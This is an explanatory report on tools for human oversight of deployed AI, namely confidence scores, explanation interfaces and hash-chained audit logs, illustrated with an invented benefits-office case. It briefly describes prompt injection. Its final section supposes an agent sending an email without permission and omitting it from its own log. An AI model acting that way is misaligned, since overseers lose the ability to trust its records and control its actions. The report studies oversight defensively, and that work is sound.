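# Confidence scores, explanation interfaces and cryptographic audit logs as tools for human oversight of deployed AI

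## The three tools and what a reviewer sees

Human oversight of AI means assigning particular people to watch an AI system at work and step in when its actions create a risk. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity and judge its success by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Overseers often get three tools. A confidence score is a number meant to express how likely an output is to be correct. An explanation interface is any display of why the system gave that output. A tamper-evident log records what the system did in a way that lets an auditor detect later changes to its entries.

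In this invented example, a caseworker in a benefits office opens the file of a woman who has applied for help with her rent. The screen shows "Recommended: refuse" and, beside it, 0.92. Underneath is her application letter, with three sentences highlighted in yellow, one each about a savings account, a lodger and the date she moved in. The short written reason below it is that her savings exceed the limit and the lodger's rent counts as income. At the foot of the screen is a log reference, a string of letters and digits. A caseworker must sign every refusal, but grants go out without human review unless the score falls below 0.80, the office's review threshold.

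These items look like one product on the screen, but different parts of the system produced them, and each can fail while the others work. A language model read the letter and wrote "refuse". Software around the model converted the probability of that word into the confidence score of 0.92. After the model answered, a separate program determined which sentences to highlight in yellow. The written reason is a shortened version of text the model produced before it answered. The log reference comes from recording software that ran throughout.

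### Where the score comes from

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to each candidate token before picking one. A token score is a confidence score computed from those probabilities. Software interfaces usually return them as natural logarithms, where 0 means certainty and more negative numbers mean less likely tokens. In *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a tutorial from Google, Dong (2025) has a model label a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant. The label "Neutral" gets a log probability of −0.0214, which converts to a probability of 0.979, while "Positive" and "Negative" convert to about 0.008 and 0.004. Dong offers two rules for involving a person. One accepts the label only if its probability exceeds a threshold such as 90%, and the other flags it whenever the probabilities of the two most likely labels are too close. The caseworker's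 0.92 would correspond to a log probability of −0.083.

Longer answers need one more step. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write the probability of a whole answer as a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the input, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and each factor is the probability of one token given the input and the tokens before it. An answer of ten tokens, each with probability 0.95, scores only 0.60. Developers often correct for length by taking the T-th root, which brings the score back to 0.95. The same answer can therefore have either score, and the caseworker never sees which method the developer chose. The score also depends on wording, because the probability splits between "refuse" and "reject" if either would do equally well.

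Stated confidence is a score that the model writes out when asked how sure it is. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) prompts the model several times for only a number from 0 to 100 and averages the replies. This method works with any model that returns text. But the model generates a score such as "92" in the same way as it generates an answer such as "refuse", and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the score conflates whether the model has any internal sign of doubt with whether it puts that sign into words accurately. They also count hedging and refusals to answer as signals of confidence, since those are what users read.

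A developer can also run the same question many times, with some randomness in token choice, and count how often the answers agree. If 23 of 25 runs end in "refuse", the score is 0.92. The method relies on the idea, described in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), that a confident model should give stable answers. But a wrong answer can also score high if the model repeats the same mistake. If the answers are free text, the developer must group them by meaning before counting, and each file requires 25 runs.

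*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) implements 27 methods for scoring confidence, of which 10 are based on tokens, 13 on agreement and four on stated confidence. Some of the agreement methods also use token probabilities.

Not every customer can choose freely among them. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2*, that model returns log probabilities only when the developer switches reasoning off, and requesting them at any other setting produces an error. OpenAI's *model guidance* lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as models on which developers cannot switch reasoning off, so if the older rule still applies, neither returns log probabilities. In a forum post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash do not return them either, while the older 2.5 Flash does. This is one user's test, and Google may disagree.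 Still, an office that buys a recent model may have access only to stated confidence and agreement.

### Three kinds of explanation

The yellow sentences are a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. One simple method is to delete a sentence, run the model again and measure how far the probability of "refuse" drops. If it drops from 0.92 to 0.55 without the savings sentence, that sentence scores 0.37. Other methods calculate the scores differently, but the display looks much the same. Gaube and colleagues describe the equivalent for images, a tool that checks head scans for bleeding and gives the radiologist a probability and highlighted regions. A highlight is meant to show influence on the output, so the savings sentence can be highlighted even if it describes an account that the applicant closed last year.

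The written reason comes from a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer. Developers of closed models tend to withhold that text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to the company's Claude models, customers never receive the raw trace. They can get a summary written by a different model, though on many models they have to request it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with the raw reasoning withheld and a summary available on request. The caseworker's two lines may therefore be a summary of the trace, shortened again if the office's software trims it to fit the screen. Some systems instead ask the model to justify its answer afterwards, and a caseworker could not tell by looking at the reason which method produced it.

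An interpretability endpoint is a software interface that returns readings of a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between input and output. Some readings come from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a single property from those numbers, such as whether the text concerns a disability. Others come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the activity into many features, few of them active at once. People or another model then label these features. Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability research, offers sparse autoencoder readings for Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. According to Neuronpedia's *fall update*, a user can submit a text and get back the strength of one chosen feature or a list of the most active ones. Neuronpedia uses a sparse autoencoder from the company Goodfire for this model, and Goodfire's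 *Accessing Features* documents a comparable function.

If the benefits office had bought such a service, the screen might also list "savings and limits: strong", "shared housing: moderate", "foreign surname: weak". The last entry shows why an office might want the service, since a written reason is unlikely to mention an applicant's surname. A buyer would need to check what is still on sale, because API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, an entry in an independent directory, reports that the company is merging its Ember interface into a broader platform called Silico.

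An explanation of any kind is faithful to the degree that it identifies what caused the output. An explanation can read well without being very faithful.

### What a log entry holds

For the invented case, the entry behind the reference might look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | The letter, a bank statement and the office's standing instructions to the model |
| Model version | The model name the office requested and the name the vendor reported back |
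| Tool calls | One search of the tax register, with the query and the result |
| Output | "Refuse", 0.92, the three sentences and the written reason |
| Reviewer's action | Who signed, what the screen showed, the decision and the time |

A tool call is a request from the model to other software, here a database. Tool calls take up most of the log when the system is an agent, which carries out a chain of actions by itself. The log gives two names for the model version, following the logging tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), which records both because the model behind the name a customer requests may change. Many tamper-evident logs link their entries in a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint that depends on all earlier entries.

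Specialists disagree about whether the reasoning trace belongs in the log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) includes it, as does *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which asks developers to record even the plans an agent rejected. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) deliberately leaves it out because traces vary between providers and versions, they raise privacy and intellectual property problems, and a vendor's contract may forbid storing them. Vendors of closed models have already partly decided the question for their customers. Anthropic, for example, returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form, so an office could store it but would need Anthropic to decrypt it. Without the trace, reviewers lose some evidence of why an agent acted, but some causes are still visible in the inputs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of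 a prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in the material an agent reads in order to divert it. The log would contain both the planted text and the agent's change in behavior.

A log can easily record too little about the reviewer's own action. *Agent Flight Recorder* records whether a person approved the action, who approved it and when, and what the approval request looked like. It also recommends a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to that one action. The trade publication TechTarget distinguishes an audit trail, which can show that an approval took place, from a decision trail, which also shows what the reviewer saw and what that person accepted, edited or rejected. If the office later changes its screen layout, only a decision trail will show whether the caseworker's screen displayed the yellow sentences.

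### Three questions, asked at two times

A reviewer wants to know whether an output is right, why the system gave it, and what happened. The confidence score helps with the first question, but only for outputs as a group. If the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often outputs are correct, then about 92 of every 100 outputs with this score are correct, but the caseworker cannot tell from the score whether this applicant is one of the other eight. Explanations address why the system gave the output. They also help the reviewer judge whether it is right when the reviewer can check them against the file and find, for instance, that the savings belong to the applicant's mother. The log records what happened, but even a perfect log does not show that a refusal was right.

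The questions are easy to confuse. A caseworker might read a confidence score of 0.92 as the strength of the case against the applicant, or take a log reference as a sign that somebody has already checked.

Which tool matters depends on when the review happens. Before the refusal letter goes out, the caseworker can still stop it. He has perhaps a few minutes and works from the score, the explanation and the file. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight and distinguish it from slower kinds, in which developers or compliance officers look at many outputs together and then retrain the system or restrict its use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses related terms, describing a person as "in the loop" when approving each decision, as the caseworker does with refusals, "on the loop" when watching and intervening in exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting goals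 and reviewing overall performance. It adds that review over the loop needs a record of actions as well as predictions.

Suppose the applicant appeals four months later. The office has since moved to a newer model, the caseworker has handled several hundred other files, and rerunning the letter would show only how the new model handles it. The appeal panel needs the log, including the score and explanation the caseworker saw. It is too late to prevent the refusal, but the panel can reverse it and look for others like it.

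### An accurate signal and a better decision

Two tests apply to each tool. The first is whether its signal is accurate, meaning that scores match results, an explanation is faithful, or the log matches what took place. The second is whether the reviewer makes better decisions with the signal than without it.

A tool can give accurate information without helping the reviewer catch errors. Suppose 100 refusals each have a confidence score of 0.92, and eight of them are wrong. The score exactly matches the share of correct refusals, but if the caseworker signs all 100, he catches none of the eight, just as he would have without the score. A tool can also help when its information is inaccurate. An explanation interface might highlight a sentence that had no influence on the output, but the highlight prompts the caseworker to reread the letter, and he notices that the move-in date rules out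 the refusal.

Gaube and colleagues identify three conditions on the reviewer's side. The relevant information has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. An accurate score on the screen meets only the first of these. A fair version of the second test therefore gives comparable reviewers the same files with and without the aid. It counts both the wrong outputs they accept and the right ones they overturn, because counting only the first would favour a reviewer who rejects everything.

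The best-known way to fail the second test is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) draws on older research into cockpits and control rooms to divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. The caseworker commits the first kind if he signs a refusal that the bank statement contradicts, and the second if he overlooks a missing medical certificate because nothing in that part of the screen was yellow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names several sources of the bias, including a preference for mental shortcuts and a belief that the machine's judgement is better than one's own. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to stay aware of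 the tendency, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) sets out. The opposite failure also occurs, when people who have sat through too many false alarms stop using an aid even where it is good.

There are several kinds of evidence on the two tests. Mathematical proofs set limits on what any score, explanation or log can guarantee. Researchers test the tools alone, against known answers and known causes, and run experiments with human reviewers. Organisations report on routine use, and investigators report on incidents in which they had to rely on the logs. Laws and standards show what regulators require, but not whether it works.

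## What can be proved about confidence scores and explanations

Some facts about confidence scores and explanations follow from definitions alone, so they hold for every model, even untested ones. These facts help determine whether a score or explanation is accurate, but not what a caseworker will do with it.

### Calibration and ranking

Put exactly, calibration means that a fraction $p$ of the outputs scored $p$ are correct. To check this, an analyst needs the score $c_i$ of each output and a mark $z_i$, which is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts $N$ outputs into $M$ bins by score, finds the gap in each bin $B_m$ between the share of correct outputs and the average score, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

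$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between score and mark:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

Both are errors, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, and higher is better. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains it through pairs. Take every pair of one correct and one wrong output, and count the share in which the correct one has the higher score, with half credit for ties:

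$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

Here $c^{+}$ is the score of a correct output and $c^{-}$ is the score of a wrong one. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

Suppose a system makes 100 decisions and gets 90 right, and an office can attach either of two scorers to it.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.90 for all 100 | 0.95 for 80, 0.60 for 20 |
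| Right decisions | 90 of 100 | 78 of the 80, 12 of the 20 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.02 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.068 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Errors among 20 reviewed decisions | 2 on average | 8 |

Scorer A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing what to review. It gives all 100 decisions the same score, so an office with time to recheck 20 would have to pick them at random. Scorer B is slightly less well calibrated, but the 20 decisions it scores at 0.60 include eight of the ten errors. Under the benefits office's review threshold of 0.80, only those 20 decisions would go to a person if the office used B, and none would if it used A.

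The Brier score favours B because it rewards both calibration and discrimination, which the Murphy decomposition separates. Both scorers start from 0.090, which depends only on the system being right 90% of the time. B's small miscalibration adds 0.0005, and its separation of safe decisions from doubtful ones, called resolution, subtracts 0.0225. Both terms are zero for A. Something similar happens with real models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports three confidence signals with ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart, although agreement between repeated answers had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The pooled figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

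Developers can end up with something like Scorer A without intending to. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained a model with a reward that penalised badly calibrated stated confidence. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise, because the model went on choosing among a few high values. Part of their explanation is a proof about the Brier score. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being correct and the model always states $c$, the expected penalty is

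$$p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

The $p(1-p)$ part of the expected penalty is unavoidable. The other part disappears only if the model outputs $p$, so a model that almost never outputs a value near 0.6 gets a larger expected penalty than necessary on answers with a 0.6 chance of being correct. If it outputs 0.95 for such an answer, the expected penalty is 0.36 instead of the minimum 0.24.

Each measure can also mislead on its own. ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bins. If 50 decisions are scored 0.99 and 50 are scored 0.81, with 45 right in each group, a single bin from 0.8 to 1 gives an ECE of 0 because the errors cancel. Splitting that bin at 0.9 gives an ECE of 0.09. *V-ECE* (2026) points out that ECE also doesn't show whether a scorer is overconfident or underconfident. Scorer B is a little underconfident at 0.95, since 97.5% of its 80 decisions at that score are right. If only 74 of them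 had been right, its ECE would still be 0.02, but six errors would have gone unreviewed instead of two.

The Brier score depends on the system's accuracy as well as the quality of the confidence scores. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) proves that higher accuracy usually improves the Brier score even if the confidence behaviour stays the same. If the system behind Scorer A got 95 decisions right and A still gave each one 0.90, A's Brier score would drop to 0.05. This is better than Scorer B's, even though A's scores still wouldn't show which decisions were more likely to be right. Brier scores from different papers may also be on different scales, because the version for questions with several options, used in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), runs from 0 to 2.

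AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer halved all of Scorer B's scores, AUROC would stay at 0.83, but every score would fall below 0.80 and the caseworkers would have to read all 100 decisions. An office with enough checked decisions can correct a bad scale afterwards, but it cannot repair Scorer A, because no rescaling will separate cases that share a score. So a buyer should ask for measures of both ranking and calibration, and probably for the error count at the threshold it means to use. It may have to compute these itself. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

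### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a single one, with a proved minimum for how often such sets contain the right answer. For example, if the benefits office's system chooses between "grant", "refuse" and "ask for documents", it might return both "grant" and "ask for documents" for one application. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method makes no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives step-by-step instructions for the version most people use.

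1. The office sets aside 500 old files that the model never saw in training and for which it knows the right answer.
2. It runs the model on each file and computes a misfit value, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high value means that the model was badly wrong.
3. It chooses an error rate $\alpha$ that it can tolerate, say 10%. It then sorts the $n = 500$ values from low to high and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, here the 451st. Suppose that value is 0.70. This is the threshold.
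4. For each new file it keeps every answer whose misfit value would be 0.70 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.30.

A letter for which the model gives "refuse" 0.92 gets a set with one answer. A letter with "refuse" at 0.52 and "grant" at 0.40 gets both, and the office can send it to a caseworker. If $C(X)$ is the set for a new file $X$ and $Y$ is its right answer, the guarantee, called coverage, is

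$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The upper limit requires a small rule for breaking ties.

If the new file comes from the same source as the 500 old ones, its misfit value is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 451 is therefore 451/501, just over 90%. This holds regardless of the model's quality, so conformal prediction works with any score, including stated confidence or agreement between runs. An office can use it even if its vendor withholds token probabilities. But a poor score produces less useful sets. Angelopoulos and Bates note that random scores produce random selections of answers, which are large enough to include the right one 90% of the time but useless.

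The 90% is also an average over files. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine two groups of people, one making up 90% of cases and the other 10%. If the sets always contain the right answer for the large group and never for the small one, coverage is 90% and the guarantee still holds. In the benefits office, the small group might be applicants who write in a second language. A caseworker would like 90% coverage for the individual applicant, but mathematicians have proved that no method can promise this in general without further assumptions. The office can get 90% coverage for each group it can identify by running the procedure separately for each one, but it has to identify the groups beforehand and have enough old files from each.

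Averaging causes a less obvious problem if the office acts automatically whenever a set contains only one answer. Of 1,000 new files, about 100 may have sets that miss the right answer. If 700 files have single-answer sets and all the misses fall among them, one automatic decision in seven is wrong, even though the guarantee holds exactly. Misses may well be concentrated in single-answer sets, since a set with two of the three possible answers is more likely to include the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking coverage separately for each set size, and an office that uses set size to decide what people review should require this check.

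The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of held-out files. An unlucky draw gives a threshold that is too tight, and the office then uses it for every later case. With a target of 90%, actual coverage typically lies between 88% and 92% for 1,000 held-out files, and between about 84% and 95% for 100.

All of this depends on new files resembling the old ones. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a system that predicts diseases from scans. Its developers set the threshold on equal numbers of infants and adults, but in use only 5% of patients are infants. If the sets contained the right diagnosis for 99% of the infants and 81% of the adults, coverage would be 90% on the held-out scans and about 82% in the hospital. Here the developers know the new mix, so they can correct for it by giving each adult scan 19 times the weight of an infant scan when they compute the threshold.

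That correction works only if the link between the scan and the diagnosis stays the same. If the government raises the savings limit, the same letter has a different right answer, and the office needs newly checked files. If the vendor changes the model, the office also needs a new threshold, because the old misfit values came from the old model. A weaker guarantee covers gradual change. If all held-out files have equal weight and each comes from a distribution at distance $\epsilon$ from today's (0 means identical, 1 means entirely different), the guaranteed minimum coverage is about $1-\alpha-2\epsilon$. A distance of 0.1 lowers that minimum from 90% to about 70%. Nobody knows the distance exactly, so an office has to keep checking a sample of recent decisions.

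In all these formulas, the "right" answer is whatever the held-out files record. If the office treats its caseworkers' past decisions as the right answers, then 90% of the time the sets will contain the decision a caseworker would have made, which may be a mistake.

### The limits of feature attribution

No comparable guarantee exists for highlighted sentences. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known proofs about feature attribution, and they are negative results. They concern methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits it gives the features in one case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is the sum of two smaller models, each feature's credit is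 the sum of its credits in those two. Both properties seem desirable, and two of the most widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have them. SHAP averages a feature's effect over combinations of the other features, while Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the case.

People read attributions to infer something else, such as whether the output would rise if a certain feature rose a little. Any rule for drawing that inference has a sensitivity, which is how often it gives "yes" when the truth is yes, and a specificity, which is how often it gives "no" when the truth is no. Someone who ignores the model and answers "yes" at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%. The two always add up to 100% for random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for complete and linear methods, and for a class of models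 rich enough to bend in many places, as neural networks easily are, no rule can guarantee a total above 100%.

Two invented models, each with one input, show why. The input is the applicant's savings in thousands, and the output is a score for refusal. Each model's score changes linearly between the points in the table.

| Savings | 0 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
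| Model G | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The applicant has savings of 10. The baseline is three earlier applicants with savings of 0, 5 and 20, for whom both models average 0.4. Because savings are the only feature, completeness requires the credit to be 0.6 minus 0.4, or +0.2, in both models. But an extra thousand in savings raises the score in F and lowers it in G. A caseworker who takes +0.2 to mean that more savings make refusal more likely is right about F and wrong about G. Any other reading of +0.2 also gives the same answer for both models, so it can do no better than a guess at the direction of the effect. The credit depends on the distant applicants in the baseline and does not change with the slope at 10.

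This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that every SHAP value is misleading. A reviewer who sees only the credit still cannot tell which kind of model produced it, though a defender of these methods could fairly say that nobody would build Model G. The problem can also arise in simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features, and avoids the problem by giving credit to groups of features instead of single ones.

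Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, drop the requirement that a method be complete and linear, and ask how much an explanation narrows down the model. They compare all the models that could have given a particular output with those that would also have given the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the second collection is less complex, by a standard measure of how flexibly a collection of functions can fit data. For complex models on tabular data, SHAP values and slopes fail this test, as do counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have altered the decision. These methods pass if the developer can vouch that the model is simple, that its output changes slowly with the input, or that the explanation holds for a whole neighbourhood of similar cases. In the savings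 example, a promise from the developer that the score keeps rising all the way from 5 to 15 would rule out both F and G, and the caseworker could rely on the direction.

### Asking one question at a time

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding first what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. The office can find out whether an extra thousand in savings would raise the score by running the model twice, once with savings of 10 thousand and once with 11 thousand. The theorem is no obstacle, because the office no longer has to infer the slope from a number that does not contain it. More runs are needed when there are many features and the question covers a whole neighbourhood of cases. Extra runs take little compute with a small credit model, but much more with a language model that processes every letter in full.

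Deciding which question to ask also resolves some apparent disagreements between methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that there are at least two kinds of SHAP value. The interventional kind measures how the output changes if someone sets a feature to its baseline value. The conditional kind measures how the expected output changes once someone learns the feature's value. The two agree only when the features are independent. If a model uses savings and ignores home ownership, but homeowners tend to have more savings, ownership gets no interventional credit. It does get conditional credit, because learning that an applicant owns a home makes high savings more likely. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses ownership needs the interventional value, but a screen labelled only "SHAP" doesn't show which kind it displays.

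An explanation can correctly show which features a model uses and still mislead a reviewer who wants to know which features are related to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that many popular explanation methods assign importance to features with no statistical link to what the model predicts. Suppose a one-off tax refund has inflated an applicant's bank balance, and the model subtracts the refund to recover her usual savings. The refund is unrelated to eligibility, but such a method assigns it importance because the model uses it. That attribution is faithful to the model, but a reviewer would be wrong to treat the refund as a reason to refuse her.

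The yellow highlights on the caseworker's screen come from deleting a sentence and running the model again, which is a direct query of this kind. The credits need not add up to any particular total, so the method is not complete and the theorem does not cover it. It can still mislead. If the savings and the lodger's rent are each enough for a refusal, deleting either sentence alone changes nothing, and both get a credit of zero. Scoring sentences in groups can reveal their joint effect, but a letter with thirty sentences has 435 pairs to try. If the caseworker has a particular doubt, such as whether the system would still refuse if the savings belonged to the applicant's mother, the office can avoid most of that work by changing that one line and rerunning the letter. The result holds for that letter and that version of the model.

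## What can be proved about a log, and tests with planted omissions

A log can offer a firmer guarantee than a confidence score or an explanation because an auditor can detect changes to old entries. But this depends on who else holds a fingerprint of the log, and the guarantee doesn't cover events that nobody logged.

### A chain of four entries

The fingerprints come from a hash function, usually SHA-256, which turns data of any length into 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same result. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of entry $i$ is

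$$h(i) = \text{SHA-256}\bigl(h(i-1),\ i,\ \text{entry}_i\bigr)$$

where $h(0)$ is a row of zeros. Suppose the benefits office's log for one application has these four entries. The fingerprints are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Stored fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application letter arrives | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Register search finds savings of 4,000 | 03b9 | e817 |
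| 3 | Model output: "refuse", 0.92 | d452 | 55fa |
| 4 | Caseworker signs the refusal | 9a60 | 2b0d |

The applicant appeals, and somebody at the office changes 4,000 to 40,000 in entry 2 so that the refusal looks justified. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets the fingerprint e817 for entry 2, but the log has 03b9. The fingerprints of entries 3 and 4 don't match either, because each depends on the one before. Entry 1 still matches, so the auditor knows that the mismatch starts at entry 2.

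But the office can do the same arithmetic and replace the last three stored fingerprints with the recomputed ones. The log is then consistent again, and indistinguishable from an honest log of a search that found 40,000. *AuditWeave* (2026) and *BioFirewall* (2026), which describe hash-chained logs for AI-assisted work, both acknowledge that a chain cannot expose an operator who recomputes it.

A checkpoint held elsewhere can reveal that a log was rewritten. Suppose the appeal tribunal received the message "entry 4, 9a60" on the evening of the decision, where 9a60 is the entry's fingerprint. The rewritten log has the fingerprint 2b0d at entry 4, so the tribunal knows that somebody changed the history, although it cannot recover the original text from the fingerprint.

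The office cannot construct a false history that also ends in 9a60 without breaking the hash function, SHA-256. If two different four-entry logs had the same last fingerprint, the inputs to the last step would either differ or match. If they differ, someone has found two inputs with the same SHA-256 result. If they match, the logs agree on entry 4 and on fingerprint 3, and the same reasoning applies to entry 3, and so on back to the start. Two different logs can therefore share a checkpoint only if, at some step, different inputs give the same result.

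The checkpoint should include the number of entries because, as *BioFirewall* points out, a valid chain stays valid when entries are removed from the end. An office that deletes the caseworker's signature from the end still has a valid chain of three entries.

Secret keys and signatures protect against an intruder who can edit the stored log but does not have the key. They do not protect against the office, which has the key and can sign whatever it rewrites. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks logs on a four-level scale, from unprotected through append-only and hash-chained to signed, and puts signed logs at the top because outsiders can check them without relying on the original system. That ranking makes sense against intruders, but if the operator is under suspicion, an unsigned hash chain with an outside checkpoint is better evidence than a signed one without a checkpoint. *A Black Box for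 Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that outsiders must still trust the operator when it keeps logs within its own systems.

*Agent Flight Recorder* tested its layers by tampering with an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten positions. It reports that a chain alone exposed edits and deletions at every position except the final entry, because no later fingerprint depends on that entry. The chain also exposed none of the ten forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of history and shows each to a different auditor. Checkpoints on a public blockchain exposed all ten. These rates confirm that the code implements the mathematics correctly, but they have little bearing on how often anyone catches tampering in practice.

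Entries written since the last checkpoint have no such protection. *Agent Flight Recorder* publishes a checkpoint after every 100 events, so at one event per second an intruder could rewrite up to 100 seconds of history. At assumed prices, checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The argument for a blockchain is that disputing organisations need not agree beforehand on whom to trust. *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and it did not test the alternatives. A benefits office and a tribunal that already deal with each other could probably use a daily message instead.

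### Finding one entry among a million

A chain is awkward if the tribunal wants to check a single entry. To connect entry 2 to a checkpoint taken at entry 1,000,000, it would need every entry in between, and nearly all of them concern other applicants. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. If $L_1$ to $L_4$ are the fingerprints of four separate entries and $H$ is the hash function, then

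$$N_{12} = H(L_1, L_2), \qquad N_{34} = H(L_3, L_4), \qquad R = H(N_{12}, N_{34})$$

The root $R$ is the checkpoint. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the office gives the tribunal the entry, $L_1$ and $N_{34}$. The tribunal computes $L_2$ from the entry, combines it with $L_1$ to get $N_{12}$, combines that with $N_{34}$, and checks that the result matches the root it already holds. This is called an inclusion proof, and it discloses nothing readable about the other three entries.

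A proof for a log of four entries needs two extra fingerprints, and each doubling of the log adds one. Twenty doublings of a single entry give just over a million, so a proof for a log that size takes about 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports 448 bytes, or 14 fingerprints, for 10,000 entries in a prototype that records what agents do on personal computers. A second kind of short proof, called a consistency proof, shows that yesterday's log is the beginning of today's, so the tribunal can move to a newer checkpoint without rereading the log.

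These methods predate their use in AI. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked fingerprints to Haber and Stornetta's work on dating digital documents. In 1999 Schneier and Kelsey designed a log for a machine that an intruder might take over, so that the intruder could not alter entries from before the break-in without being detected. Crosby and Wallach added trees with short proofs in 2009, and Zhang cites their figure of 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events. Certificate Transparency then used the method across the internet, in public logs of the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

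Agent developers have adopted almost none of this. *Auditable Agents* found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches it surveyed. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one, though three kept their own append-only log. The model had to cite a file and line for each verdict, and a model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen.

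### Two histories, one log

The discussion so far has been about integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the log's entries. Auditors usually have broader questions, such as whether a caseworker signed every refusal. Answering these also requires completeness, meaning that the log contains every event it should. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that integrity cannot substitute for completeness.

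The proof depends on a simple model of who writes each record. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. It can leave out an action but never records one that did not happen. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the model assumes that the account's owner gave it.

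In a given month, an agent might send only emails a and b, both with valid permission. Or it might also send c without permission and leave it out of the log. The log would be identical in both cases, including its fingerprints, signatures and any checkpoint that a third party received. An auditor who reads only this log must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases. "Every email had permission" would be false in the second case, and "some email lacked permission" would be false in the first, so an auditor who wants never to be wrong can only answer that the records do not settle whether every email had permission.

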